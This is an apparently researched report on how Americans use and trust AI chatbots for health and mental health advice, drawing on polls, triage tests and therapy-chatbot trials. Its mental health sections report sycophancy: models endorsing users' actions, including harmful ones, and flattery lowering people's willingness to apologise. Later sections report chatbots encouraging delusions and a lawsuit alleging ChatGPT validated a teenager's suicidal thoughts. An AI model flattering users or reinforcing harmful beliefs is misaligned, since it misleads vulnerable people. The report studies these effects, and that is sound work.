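Americans ask AI about their health much more often than in 2024, but the public as a whole trusts the answers only slightly more, if at all. Most people who use chatbots for health trust them to some degree, although few rate them as highly as a doctor. In experiments, LLMs have often given good medical answers without making the people who used them better at deciding what to do.

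### How many people ask

KFF, the American health policy organisation, asked adults the same question in June 2024 and May 2026, and KFF (2026) published the full results side by side:

| How often adults use AI for health information | June 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 7% |
| At least once a week | 7% | 13% |
| At least once a month | 4% | 9% |
| Occasionally | 19% | 31% |
| Never | 63% | 41% |

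The share of people who ask chatbots health questions at least once a month rose from 17% to 29%. Daily use hardly changed, and about half of the new users ask only occasionally.

The trend in using AI for health is more certain than the level of use. In a separate poll that ended on 2 March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32% of adults had used AI for advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. Yet in May, 59% said they used it for health at least occasionally. Use can't have grown that much in ten weeks. Some people who chose "occasionally" may have been thinking of a single question they asked long ago, or of an AI summary they happened to see.

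Other pollsters' figures also depend on the wording. In October 2025, a survey by the research organisation NORC found that 27% of adults had used AI for health information at least once (Burke-Garcia, 2025, *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information*). In the same month, Pew found that 22% got health information from chatbots at least sometimes and another 18% did so rarely (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*).

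Pew asked again in June 2026, but about eight specific reasons for using chatbots for health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of adults used them for at least one. Because the questions were different, this figure is not evidence of a rise from 22%, or of a fall from the roughly 40% who had used chatbots for health at least rarely.

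NORC repeated its survey after a year and found that the largest increases in use of AI for health information were among people aged 45 and over and first-time users (*One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*). In 2025, older adults were the least likely to have tried AI for health, so the people who ask AI health questions are becoming more like the rest of the population.

OpenAI reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide were about health and that over 40 million people asked about it every day. ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and 5% of that would be 125 million. But when YouGov asked Americans where they first turn for health information, only 8% named AI tools, while 24% named a search engine and 22% a health professional.

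### Whether trust has grown

In KFF's March 2026 poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. In 2024, KFF had reported that only 36% of AI users trusted chatbots for health information. KFF defined users differently in the two polls, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that trust doubled. The 2024 users were the roughly 64% of adults who had ever used or interacted with AI, while the 2026 users were the 29% who had asked it about their physical health in the past year. Someone who used ChatGPT to write emails but would never ask it about a rash was therefore counted as a user only in 2024.

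Figures for all adults avoid this problem. In 2024, 29% trusted chatbots for health information. The 2026 figures for users and non-users imply an overall share of:

(0.29 × 69%) + (0.71 × 18%) ≈ 33%

A four-point difference between polls of this size could easily be due to chance, so trust grew by a few points at most, while monthly use rose by 12 points.

Use could have grown this much without anyone becoming more trusting. In 2024, more people trusted chatbots for health (29%) than used them for it every month (17%). Many of the new users may have already expected good answers but not yet had a reason to ask. KFF's polls can't show how many, because each one surveyed a different sample of people.

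#### Confidence in telling true from false

In KFF's 2024 poll, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true information from false when it came from a chatbot. In May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 56% were confident that they could do so with health information and advice from a chatbot. These results do not establish a complete reversal, because the 2024 question was about chatbot information in general.

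The change in wording could have raised or lowered the result. In 2024, people trusted chatbots much less on health than on cooking or home maintenance, so a question about health might make them more doubtful. But they may feel better able to judge advice about their own bodies than answers about a subject like foreign politics.

The newer 56% is a share of all adults, though ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reported it as a share of people who use AI for health. Among adults who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident, compared with 51% of everyone else.

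The growth in use explains very little of the difference between the two polls. If only 17% of adults had been monthly users in 2026, with confidence still at 69% among monthly users and 51% among everyone else, overall confidence would have been about 54%, compared with 42% in 2024. The rest of the difference must come from the new wording or from greater confidence among people in general, including those who seldom or never ask a chatbot about health.

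Confidence is also not the same as skill, as the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed.

#### Three polls of users

Three polls within about five months asked people who used AI for health what they thought of the information, and their headline figures differed widely. Pew Research Center found that 18% of users rated the information extremely or very accurate. A survey by Gallup and the non-profit West Health found that 33% of recent users trusted it (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). KFF's figure was 69%.

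| Poll | Who answered | Positive | In between | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2025 | People who ever get health information from chatbots | 18% extremely or very accurate | Most: somewhat accurate | 23% |
| Gallup, October to December 2025 | People who had used AI for health in the past 30 days | 33% trust it | 33% | 34% |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | People who had used AI for physical health in the past year | 69% trust it a great deal or a fair amount | Not an option | 31% |

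The results differ mostly because the polls offered different answers in the middle of the scale. KFF's respondents had to choose between a fair amount of trust and not much, while Pew's could call the information "somewhat accurate" and Gallup's could say they neither trusted nor distrusted it. The shares giving negative answers are much closer, at 23% to 34%. The polls suggest that about a quarter to a third of people who use AI for health have serious doubts about it, and a large group has mild doubts. In Gallup's survey, only 4% strongly trusted the information's accuracy.

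In Pew's survey, 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. As with chatbots in general, trust could lead to frequent use or result from it.

People can also find an answer useful without thinking it very accurate. In June 2026, 47% of users in the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and only 5% unhelpful. For example, an explanation of a laboratory report can help a patient understand what a doctor says later, even if the patient doubts parts of the explanation.

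#### Chatbots compared with doctors

People rate chatbots well below doctors as a source of health information. In the October 2025 survey by Pasquini and colleagues, 65% of people who got health information from health care providers called it highly accurate, compared with 48% of those who got it from major health websites such as WebMD, 18% of those who got it from chatbots, and 7% of those who got it from social media. In a 2026 KFF survey of women aged 18 to 49, 86% trusted health care providers for reliable information and 25% trusted AI tools.

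In the NORC survey, 6% of adults trusted AI more than their own provider and another 15% trusted the two equally. Burke-Garcia also reported that roughly half of respondents said clear sourcing would raise their confidence in AI health information, while a third said nothing would.

Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) cites a national poll by Ohio State University's medical centre that found a much-quoted decline in the share of people open to AI being part of their care, from 52% in 2024 to 42%. Openness to AI in care is different from willingness to ask a chatbot health questions. A patient might dislike the idea of a hospital using software to read a scan and still ask ChatGPT what the scan report means, because the patient controls that use and can ignore the answer.

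### Cost and access to care

Some people use AI because they can't see a doctor, but the share varies greatly with the wording of the question. In KFF's March poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit. In Pew's June survey, 22% of all adults used chatbots for health partly because they were cheap or free, which is about 65% of those who used them for health.

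Pew's figure is much higher because even people who can afford care may like that a chatbot is free. KFF and Gallup asked about cost as a barrier to care, so their figures are better estimates of how many people use a chatbot because they can't afford care.

Using chatbots because care is unavailable or unaffordable is more common among the young and the poor. KFF found that 38% of users under 30 gave the lack of a provider or appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost. Gallup found that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

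Poor access to care doesn't explain most use of chatbots for health. Pew found that upper-income adults were more likely than others to use them this way, and in KFF's May poll about three in ten people at every income level did so monthly. Pew also found that uninsured people were somewhat more likely to use chatbots for health, even after accounting for age and income, but KFF found no such difference for physical health.

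Speed was the most common motive in both polls. In KFF's poll, 65% of users said a major reason was to get quick information or support, 41% to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% to look things up privately. Only 18% said a major reason was that AI was as reliable as a provider, though 65% called this at least a minor reason. OpenAI reported that about seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours.

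People without a doctor have the most to gain from a good answer, because they may have no other advice, but they are also the least likely to have someone who can correct a bad one. NORC's second survey found slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. This could reflect the quality of the answers they received, but people with no alternative may also judge answers more generously.

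### What people do after asking

In KFF's March poll, 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice did not follow up with a doctor or other provider. Among users under 30, the share was nearly six in ten, since 36% of adults that age had used AI for this purpose and about 21% had done so without following up.

These figures don't show how many people checked an answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a blood test while waiting for an appointment counts as following up if they keep the appointment, even if they never mention the answer. In Gallup's survey, 59% of recent users had researched a question before seeing a doctor and 56% had done so after a visit. Skipping a follow-up can also be reasonable. The most common subject in that survey was nutrition and exercise, which includes questions few people need a doctor to answer, such as how much protein an egg contains.

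The published questionnaire for KFF's June 2026 report shows that KFF asked only people who used social media for health how often they verified health information. Of those people, 36% followed up with a doctor every time or most of the time, 35% consulted another online source and 21% checked a government website. The report's summary nevertheless links the confidence of "social media and AI users" to the small number who verify health information with a doctor or another source. AI users may behave quite differently, since they have usually asked a specific question, while people often come across health claims on social media by chance.

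Many people also use AI for health without trusting it. In KFF's March poll, 31% of people who had asked AI about physical health didn't trust it to give reliable health information. They may use it to get ideas to raise with a doctor, or ask only about minor problems. Their distrust offers some protection from bad advice, but it can also lead them to dismiss a correct warning.

### Experiments on medical answers

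Researchers have tested in several ways whether people are right to trust an LLM's medical answers, and the results depend as much on the user as on the LLM.

#### Judging written answers

In the best-known early study, the original ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, answered 195 patient questions that doctors had already answered on Reddit (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum*). Three health professionals judged each pair of answers without knowing who had written which. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 79% of their judgements and rated 79% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'.

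The comparison's design favoured ChatGPT in some respects. The doctors were volunteers writing to strangers, and their answers averaged about 50 words, while ChatGPT's averaged more than 200. The judges rated overall quality but did not rate accuracy separately. The study is good evidence that even the first ChatGPT could write answers that professionals liked, but it didn't test whether patients would understand these answers or act on them sensibly.

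In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people without medical training a mixture of answers, some by doctors on a health website and some by GPT-3, an LLM older than ChatGPT. Doctors had already sorted GPT-3's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from a doctor. They rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow inaccurate AI advice as advice from a doctor.

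GPT-3 made many more errors than current models, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often people get bad advice today. The participants also had no symptoms to worry about and were only predicting what they would do. The finding that they had trouble spotting inaccurate answers is more likely to still apply, because newer models write at least as fluently.

#### When people have to use the chatbot themselves

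It is easier to read a finished answer than to get one from a chatbot yourself. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave each of 1,298 British adults one of ten written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently the person in it should seek care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

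The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models:

| | LLMs on their own | People using an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used an LLM did no better on either measure than those who relied on their usual sources, such as a search engine.

Part of the loss occurred when people described the problem. Many left out details a doctor would have asked about, and the LLMs often answered without asking for them. More was lost after the LLMs replied. They mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but usually alongside others, and participants often chose the wrong one or forgot the right one. Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain, and the LLM told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

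Participants who were given the right diagnosis by the LLM but reported a wrong one relied on it too little, at least on that point. Being more sceptical would not have helped them, nor would trusting the LLM more, unless they could tell which of its suggestions was right.

The participants were acting out a scenario, so they couldn't check how their chest felt when the LLM asked. Real patients can check their symptoms and have more reason to be careful, but they may also be frightened or leave out something embarrassing. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Repeating the experiment with current chatbots would show whether the gap has closed.

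#### Tests of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) evaluates the feature's advice on how urgently to seek care. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses.

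ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergency cases. For example, it advised some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital. Its advice on borderline cases often became less urgent when a relative in the scenario had played down the symptoms.

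The researchers deliberately included difficult cases, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT Health would miss half of all real emergencies. The cases were also complete written descriptions, whereas real users might leave out the crucial symptom, as many of Bean and colleagues' participants did, or mention it only after a follow-up question. OpenAI has released several newer models since the test, and the results may not apply to them.

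Tests of general chatbots have the same weakness. EMARKETER's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist* cites a study in BMJ Open in which chatbots gave problematic answers about half the time on subjects that attract misinformation, such as vaccines, cancer and nutrition. The researchers ran the test about a year before publishing it, and EMARKETER thought the models had probably improved since then. The September 2026 study by Agnoli and colleagues, in which Google's health summaries scored poorly on completeness, is more recent.

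#### Gains in diagnosis

Under test conditions, the best systems can now diagnose difficult cases better than doctors do. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compares the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests instead of receiving all the facts at once. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

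MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask, which addresses one weakness that Bean and colleagues found. But a simulated case supplies accurate answers and test results on request, whereas a patient at home can't order a scan and may misreport where the pain is. The study shows that trust in a good medical AI can be well founded, but not that someone using a consumer chatbot gets an equally good diagnosis or follows it.

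### Documented harm and inferred risk

Some people have come to harm after following AI advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes one of the clearest cases. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is poisonous in such amounts. He became paranoid, believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent about three weeks in hospital.

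Even in this case, it is not certain what ChatGPT told the man, because his doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have asked a question about chemistry and applied the answer to food. A case report can show that something like this happened, but not how often it happens.

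Surveys reach many more people but rarely measure harm. In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Gallup projected this to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. According to West Health (2026), about 66 million adults had ever used AI for health information. Recent users are a subset of that group, so based on the published shares, at most about nine million adults (14% of 66 million) skipped a visit.

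A skipped visit may be harmful or sensible. A person who correctly learns that a cold needs no treatment saves money and frees an appointment for someone else. The survey didn't follow up on the people who stayed at home, so it can't show how many needed care. However, 14% of recent users skipped a visit and only 4% strongly trusted the information, so at least 10% of recent users skipped a visit without strongly trusting it.

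Another 11% said that AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. That belief probably made them less likely to follow the advice. The figure excludes unsafe advice that seemed reasonable to people and may include good advice that sounded alarming.

KFF also found that people who often used social media or AI for health information were more likely to believe several false claims about vaccines. AI may not be the cause, since people who distrust official vaccine advice may look for information elsewhere. People without a doctor they trusted were also more likely to believe the claims.

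The same surveys also suggest benefits, but the evidence for them is no stronger. In Gallup's survey, 46% of people who had used AI for health information said it made them more confident when talking to a provider, 22% said it helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. These are also people's own judgements, and some of the tests they avoided may have been necessary.

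To measure harm properly, researchers would have to compare what happened to people who asked a chatbot with what would have happened if they hadn't. Suppose 50 people have an emergency and ask a chatbot, which wrongly tells 26 of them to wait, roughly the failure rate in the test of ChatGPT Health. If all 50 follow its advice, 24 go to hospital. If only 20 would have gone without asking, four more people go because of the chatbot, and a sceptic who ignored it would have been worse off on average. If 40 would have gone anyway, 16 fewer people get the urgent care they need.

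## Mental health and emotional support: trust and reliance, 2023 to 2026

Some questions people ask chatbots about mental health have answers they can check elsewhere, such as the side effects of an antidepressant. But people also want comfort, advice or a verdict on their own behaviour. If a man asks whether he was wrong to stop speaking to his brother, he cannot look up the answer, and the chatbot has heard only his side. The advice is reliable if it helps him see his situation accurately and act well, and he may not find out for months whether it did.

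People can judge a chatbot by how the conversation feels. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

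In another of the team's experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. They rated the agreeable one higher for understanding them, validating them and giving them confidence about what to do, but not for offering practical advice or new perspectives. So users can prefer a flattering chatbot without thinking it is better informed.

### How many people use chatbots for support

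Estimates range from a tenth of adults to more than a third. The highest comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49.

| Survey | Who answered | What they used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | US adults | Mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% |
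| Enock and Margetts, December 2025 | UK adults who used LLMs weekly | Personal and emotional support, at least occasionally | 31% |
| Ueda and colleagues, October 2025 | US adults aged 18–49 | Mental health concerns, in a typical week | 35% |

The two lowest figures are more similar than they appear, because KFF's 16% includes people who only looked up symptoms or compared treatments. Only 9% of adults said they had talked through personal concerns with AI as they might with a companion, close to the 10% that Gottfried and colleagues found for emotional support.

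The British figure covers only regular users. Enock and Margetts cite a national survey in which 35% of UK adults used LLMs at least weekly. If 31% of those adults used LLMs for support, that would be about 11% of all adults, again close to Pew's result. The British question also gave "asking for help with important decisions" as an example, so the figure may include people who asked a chatbot which job to take.

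Ueda and colleagues recruited people from a commercial online panel with an invitation that said the survey was about seeking help for mental health. About 70% of participants had ever seen a mental health professional, and a third had symptoms of moderate to severe depression or anxiety. The researchers warn that the sample does not represent the country. The survey's 35% figure is higher than even the 28% of adults under 30 who told KFF they had used AI for mental health at any time in the past year.

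The better national surveys therefore suggest that about one adult in ten uses a chatbot for emotional support, and that more use one to look up information about mental health. They don't show how quickly such use has grown among adults, because none has an earlier published result for the same question.

### Growth among young people

Two surveys of Americans aged 12 to 21 suggest that more young people are asking generative AI for emotional advice. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) reported that 13.1% of 1,058 respondents had ever asked it for advice when they were sad, angry or nervous. The team surveyed another 1,009 young people in November 2025, and McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* that the share had risen to 19.2%.

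The second paper dates the first survey to 2024 and says the increase happened over a year. But the first paper says the team collected that survey's responses in February and March 2025, so the surveys were about nine months apart.

Part of the increase may come from changes in the survey. The later question added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and stress is common. The second sample was also older, with 20% aged 12 to 14 compared with 30% of the first. With the first sample's mix of ages, the second survey's share would have been about 18%, so age accounts for only about one point of the six-point rise.

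Most of the growth was among people under 18. The published figures imply that the share in that group roughly doubled, from about 8% to 16%. Among those aged 18 to 21, it rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%.

The share of all young people who asked for such advice at least monthly was 8.6% in the first survey and 8.2% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among users, the share fell from 65.5% to 42.8%. As with KFF's figures for health questions in general, many of the new users seem to have tried a chatbot for this purpose without making a habit of it.

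### What users think of the advice

Among the young users, 92.7% in the first survey and 91.7% in the second called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but only 25% in the second chose "very helpful". McBain and colleagues caution that the high ratings may reflect flattery more than the quality of the advice.

In KFF's poll, 85% of adults who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the responses, including 27% who were very satisfied. About 62% of these users trusted AI tools to give reliable mental health information, compared with 16% of people who hadn't used them this way. These figures imply that about 23% of all adults trusted AI on mental health, ten points lower than the share who trusted it on health in general.

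Enock and Margetts found a larger difference. Their respondents trusted chatbots about equally on factual subjects such as health and law, but much less on personal relationships, where only 38% trusted them at least somewhat. They trusted friends, experts and online searches more.

People can also be satisfied with a conversation that changes nothing. When Pew asked chatbot users how chatbots affected their happiness, 74% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt, 16% said they helped and 9% said they hurt. But most of these people didn't use chatbots for emotional support, so the results are weak evidence about those who did.

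#### Whether they also see a professional

In KFF's poll, 42% of people who had used AI for mental health followed up with a mental health professional, while 58% of those who had used it for physical health followed up with a doctor. Some of the mental health users who didn't follow up may not have needed treatment, and others may not have been able to afford a therapist.

Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot about it. About 30% of the chatbot users had spoken to a physician in the past six months, compared with 21% of all respondents, based on figures from McBain and colleagues. People with more serious problems probably look for help in several places at once.

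It is less clear whether chatbots have changed how often people see professionals. Ueda and colleagues surveyed 511 people who had used both, and 28% said they had seen professionals less often since they started using AI for the same purpose. That doesn't prove AI replaced the visits, since people also stop seeing a therapist when they recover or lose their insurance.

The sample also included 99 heavy users, most of whom discussed their mental health with AI on most days. Respondents overall rated human professionals above AI, but heavy users rated the two almost equally. People who had thought about suicide in the past year had more than twice the odds of being heavy users, after the researchers accounted for other differences. The people who most need a professional may therefore be more likely than others to see a chatbot as equivalent to one.

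Friends and family can correct bad advice only if they know about it. In McBain and colleagues' second survey, 63% of the young users had told nobody they asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and only 16% had told a parent, teacher, physician or other trusted adult.

### What conversation records show

Emotional support looks much rarer in records of conversations than in surveys. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations classed only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, while 20% of chatbot users told Pew they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of messages and the second is a share of users. If a fifth of users sought support in a tenth of their messages, about 2% of all messages would be about support.

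In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for the most serious cases:

| What the conversations showed | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of thoughts or intent) |
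| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, calculated that more than a million people a week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By the same method, about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people twice.

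OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, because software that looks for something rare raises many false alarms. For example, if 0.10% of users expressed suicidal intent in a given week, and the software caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would report 0.15%. Nearly half of the users it flagged would be false alarms.

The estimates also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress better or worse. Many people have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some will mention them to one. But the figures do establish that the quality of ChatGPT's replies in a crisis matters to many people, even though such conversations are a very small part of its use.

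### Experiments on agreeable advice

The best-known experiments on whether flattery affects people's judgement are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), who published *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 LLMs endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

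On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The models' rate was 48% higher on average, which apparently means 48 percentage points, or about 87% in total. The models also endorsed 47% of potentially harmful actions, such as lying to an employer about having sent documents on time.

A third test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. This may reflect poor judgement rather than flattery, because each model had to choose one of two verdicts without explaining it, and random choices would have favoured the writer about half the time. Including posts whose writers had behaved well would have helped to distinguish the two.

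#### Effects on users

In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict with someone they knew and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable version were about one point more convinced that they had been in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship.

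Two other experiments, with 1,605 people in total, used invented conflicts and found larger effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

After the live conversations, participants nevertheless trusted the agreeable version's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more than the critical version's, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", although it was only repeating their own view.

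In one of the experiments with invented conflicts, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the source less, but the reply's agreement with them affected their judgement just as much.

#### The missing neutral chatbot

These experiments compared an agreeable chatbot with a disapproving one, so they can't show which of the two changed people's minds. Someone who hears that their behaviour was unacceptable may doubt themselves, and may also trust the chatbot less. Ibrahim and colleagues tested an agreeable chatbot against a neutral one with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the agreeable chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less.

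Cheng and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When they tried out neutral replies, people often took them as agreement. If that is common, a neutral chatbot may be little better than a flattering one at correcting someone who is in the wrong, and users may need to hear the other side's case explicitly.

Ibrahim and colleagues also studied 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who had a chatbot discussed a personal subject with it every other day. People with the agreeable chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one and were more inclined to act on its advice, although they were no more certain of their own views. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, but spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction might have widened over a few more months, or disappeared as the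 novelty wore off.

#### When AI advice improves decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which an ordinary LLM was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it still made people's answers more accurate on average when there was a correct answer. The LLM could supply facts that outweighed its flattery. It has much less to add in a quarrel between two friends, because its only information about the quarrel comes from one of them.

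People act on personal advice from AI. *Tailored to you* cites a study in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships and later reported following its advice. It also cites evidence that people rarely adopt moral advice when the AI gives bad reasons for it. That offers some protection, but an LLM can write plausible reasons for either side. GPT-4o wrote both the agreeable and the critical replies for Cheng and colleagues' invented conflicts.

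Some users notice the flattery and become more sceptical. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed discussions among ChatGPT users, one of whom wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation." But only about 1.3% of the discussions described such a loss of trust, and other users valued the validation as support.

### Chatbots built for therapy

Several companies and universities have built chatbots to treat depression and anxiety. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The chatbots consistently reduced symptoms of depression in the short term, but the results for anxiety were mixed.

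In the first randomised trial, students used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks while a control group received only information. Woebot reduced depression by about 0.44 standard deviations more than the information did. An effect of that size leaves the average Woebot user less depressed than about two-thirds of the control group. There was no significant difference in anxiety.

Woebot followed scripts that people had written in advance, so it could not make up facts or gradually start affirming a user's delusions. This makes its results weak evidence about ChatGPT. A trial by Heinz and colleagues is more relevant because it tested Therabot, a chatbot that generates its own replies. According to *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health care, 210 patients took part and the treatment lasted a month. Patients who used Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list. But researchers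 had trained Therabot for this purpose and monitored its messages, whereas nobody does this for people who confide in an ordinary chatbot.

Comparisons with a waiting list also don't show how much of the benefit comes from the therapy and how much from having something to talk to. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a pilot trial that randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot. A trial with about 60 people in each group can reliably detect only fairly large differences.

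### Tests of general chatbots

Most people who seek support from AI use general chatbots, which have done less well in independent tests. In 2025, Moore and colleagues tested GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models on situations a therapist might face. The models' responses stigmatized people with some conditions, such as schizophrenia, and sometimes encouraged delusions instead of gently questioning them. These models are now old, so repeating the test on current ones would provide the most useful evidence.

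OpenAI's own tests show rapid improvement. OpenAI wrote more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and used software to judge whether each reply met its standards. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 77% of the time and the October version 91%. For conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, the pass rate rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the October version than from GPT-4o.

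OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the conversations and built the model, so these results need independent confirmation. They also don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Even experts can't always tell whether a chatbot has given a good answer to a person in distress, and the person asking is much less able to judge.

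### Lawsuits after suicides

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate safeguards. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and told the court that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

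These are claims by the two sides, not findings by a court. A ruling would decide who was responsible for one death, but it wouldn't show how often chatbots make a crisis worse or better. Cheng and colleagues cite press coverage of the Raine case among reports linking sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide. But people may talk to a chatbot because they are already in despair, so the fact that they did doesn't show what caused a death. The content of the conversations is better evidence, and the courts can examine it in detail.

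#### Whether trust fell afterwards

McBain and colleagues happened to conduct one survey before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the Raines filed their lawsuit, and another after both events. Between the two surveys, the share of young users who found the advice helpful barely changed, and the share of young people who had ever asked for it rose.

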